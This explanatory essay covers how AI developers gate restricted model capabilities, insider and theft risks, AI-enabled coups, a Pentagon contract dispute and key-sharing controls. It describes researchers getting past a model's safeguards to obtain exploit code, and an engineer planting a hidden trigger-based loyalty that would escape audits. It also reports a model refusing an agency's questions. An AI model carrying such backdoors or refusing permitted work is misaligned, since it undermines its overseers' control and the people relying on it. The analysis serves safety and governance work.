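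Most public information about how Fable and Mythos differ concerns classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which announced the first such pair in June, describes classifiers as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

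Anthropic did not disclose the architecture or training methods of the June models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that Fable and Mythos differ by a control token or a removable module. The classifiers act as a switch outside the weights.

A developer can also lift restrictions one field at a time. In June, Anthropic planned a program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. This follows the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that people should have only the permissions their task requires.

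Roland and colleagues designed GRAM, their system of removable modules, with the same principle in mind. A developer with many kinds of customer would need many modules, so the researchers increased the number from 4 to 20 in their trial on children's stories. The model performed close to the baseline on topics whose modules were on. Removal became slightly less thorough as the number of modules grew, but there was still a clear gap between topics whose modules were on and those whose modules were off.

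### What a closed service can take back

A developer that still has the only copies of a model can act after a mistake, as the events of June 2026 show. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models.

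Anthropic suspended both models for every customer and trained a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic maintains that the flaw was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but Anthropic could have taken the same steps after a serious flaw. If the weights had been public, neither the suspension nor the classifier would have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

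The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. A closed service can correct that kind of mistake too. In early testing, Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. Until a developer makes such a correction, though, a legitimate researcher it hasn't approved has to use the weaker model.

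A closed service can also keep records. With the June models, Anthropic began retaining all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It logs each time a person looks at this data. Customers lose some privacy as a result, while a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to. By November, some customers could avoid the retention, and Help Net Security describes a trial in which automated monitoring runs on records stored in the customer's own systems.

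### Staff with an unrestricted version

Logging who reads customers' prompts protects customers from prying staff. It doesn't reveal what the staff themselves ask an unrestricted model to do.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer of them, which would remove one of the oldest obstacles to a coup.

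The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. The people most likely to use it for a coup, in their view, are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They identify three risk factors:

- AI workers could be loyal to an institution's leaders alone.
- An AI system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
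- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

A developer that restricts its public model and keeps an unrestricted one for itself has exclusive access by design. Competition between companies doesn't necessarily prevent this. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration of power within an AI project separately from concentration between projects, and a company with several close rivals could still leave just five people in control of its unrestricted model.

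An engineer could also use a control token to build in a secret loyalty, by training the model to obey whoever types a certain string and telling nobody. The model would behave normally in every test that didn't include the string, so an auditor who looked only at its answers would probably miss the loyalty, and might miss it even after inspecting the weights. The auditor would do better to examine the training data and code as well, and to check who can change them.

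Nobody has yet tried to stage such a coup, so the argument remains a forecast. Its premise is closer to being met in some fields than in others. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which is still a long way from replacing an army. But ordinary abuse requires much less. One unsupervised employee with an unrestricted model could break into a competitor's network or a former partner's email.

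Filtering limits what insiders can do because no version of the model, public or private, has learned the missing material. An employee who wanted the model to help with hazardous virology would have to retrain it. The company probably still has the text, but a training run uses computing time that colleagues may notice. Filtering does much less against a chief executive who wants power, because planning and persuasion depend on general abilities, and removing those would ruin the model for everyone.

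### What a thief gets

A thief who copies only the main model's weights leaves any separate classifiers behind. Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, a copy taken from a server that runs Fable should behave much like Mythos, apart from any refusals that come from training. A control token would protect no better, because the behavior it selects is in the stolen weights. Filtering the training data would still hinder a thief who wanted hazardous biology knowledge, though it would hinder a state intelligence service less than a lone criminal.

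A developer can guard a removable module separately from the rest of the model. Suppose that 1,000 servers run the core of a model and 20 of them serve approved virologists. If the virology module is only on those 20, the developer can put its strictest security there, and a thief who breaks into any of the other 980 gets only the core.

This protection reduces some of the efficiency that makes GRAM attractive. Roland and colleagues object to running separate models for separate customers partly because some of those models would rarely be used. GRAM lets one set of machines serve everyone by turning modules on and off as needed, but every machine then has to hold every module. A developer therefore has to choose between sharing servers and isolating modules. A developer using a control token can't isolate the modes, because every working copy of the weights contains both.

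Protecting the weights can also delay a developer's work. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to strengthen the protection of its weights. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that chief executive Dario Amodei did not link the delay to any particular attack. Amodei called the delay a substantial concession because the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

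Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says this practice, called distillation, happens on an industrial scale. The copy can have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has reported that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Classifiers should also help, because a copier can't learn from dangerous answers that Fable never gives. A more serious leak would occur if an approved Mythos customer resold its access.

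### When a government wants the limits lifted

A developer that can lift a norm for one customer can come under pressure to lift it for another. In 2026, Anthropic came under such pressure from the US Department of Defense.

Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited two uses of Claude: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, gives the sequence:

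- On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had also proposed invoking the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop dealing with the company.

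Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, a federal judge in California permanently blocked the designation made under one of the laws, calling the government's measures "illegal and baseless". The judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and that the company had no hidden access to models running in national security systems.

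On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion under the other law, 2–1. The majority held that this law doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

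Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The California injunction still stands, but the department can exclude Claude from its contracts under the second law.

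The appeals court's reasoning matters to developers considering a built-in switch, although the dispute itself was about contract terms and trained behavior. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't access the model after delivery. On that view, a norm the customer can't turn off is itself a supply risk, so a developer who wants defense contracts has a reason to build in a switch and give the customer control of it.

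Once the developer has switched a norm off for a customer, only the contract would limit what the customer does, and the developer might never learn of a violation inside a classified system. Without a switch, a government that wants a norm removed has to get the developer to retrain the model, or obtain the weights and retrain it itself. This takes longer and involves more people who might object, but fine-tuning is cheap enough that the need to retrain would not stop a determined government for long.

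Filtering would not have settled this dispute. A model that can summarize business emails can also summarize intercepted ones, so a developer can't prevent its use for surveillance by leaving a few subjects out of the training data. Filtering would help only if a government wanted specialist knowledge that had been left out, such as how to modify a pathogen.

The department reasonably argues that a military can't safely depend on software that may refuse an order during an operation, and that in a democracy, laws and elected officials are supposed to decide what force is acceptable. But a developer that removes every limit on request also removes a check on heads of state and military officials, whom Davidson and colleagues include among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI.

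Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the department contain similar limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. So a developer can sometimes keep both its restrictions and the customer, although a contract's exact wording may matter a good deal.

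A government can also force a developer to withdraw access. The export controls in June applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough and had to cut off everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Being able to withdraw a model quickly is useful after a mistake, but it also means that any customer can lose access because of a decision that neither they nor the developer made.

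### Sharing control

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Buying from several providers would also have made the defense department less dependent on any one company's terms.

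Developers already face some outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. OpenAI has told California's governor that it supports requiring annual independent audits. Tests before release can find a weak safeguard, but finding out what an employee does with the unrestricted version six months later requires continuing access to the company's records.

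After the June suspension, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging ways around a model's safeguards. The scale is based on how much capability a technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. It would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a serious flaw, or for a government to shut down a service over a trivial one. But it is voluntary, and the companies drafting it are among those it would apply to.

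Control can also be shared by requiring several people to approve each use of an unrestricted version. For a module stored apart from the core, cryptography can help enforce the rule. The developer encrypts the module with a secret key s, a number smaller than some large prime p, and then chooses random numbers a and b to define

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p)

Five people each receive one value, from f(1) to f(5). Any three of them can work out the curve and recover s, which is f(0), but two of them together learn nothing about s.

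Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request (an invented figure). If one person held the key, the risk would be 5%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least three of the five agree is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If all five keyholders work for the same chief executive, who can replace anyone who refuses, the real risk could be close to the risk with a single keyholder. Some of the keys would have to go to people the developer can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor. They would also need to respond quickly, or a hospital might wait days for the module during an outbreak.

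After the key is used, whoever decrypts the module could keep a copy, so the module should run only on protected hardware. Dividing a key to a control token among five people would achieve little, because one engineer with the weights could bring out the behavior without the key. External classifiers have the same weakness, since an engineer who can run the main model without them doesn't need permission to turn them off. With either design, several people would have to share control over access to the weights.
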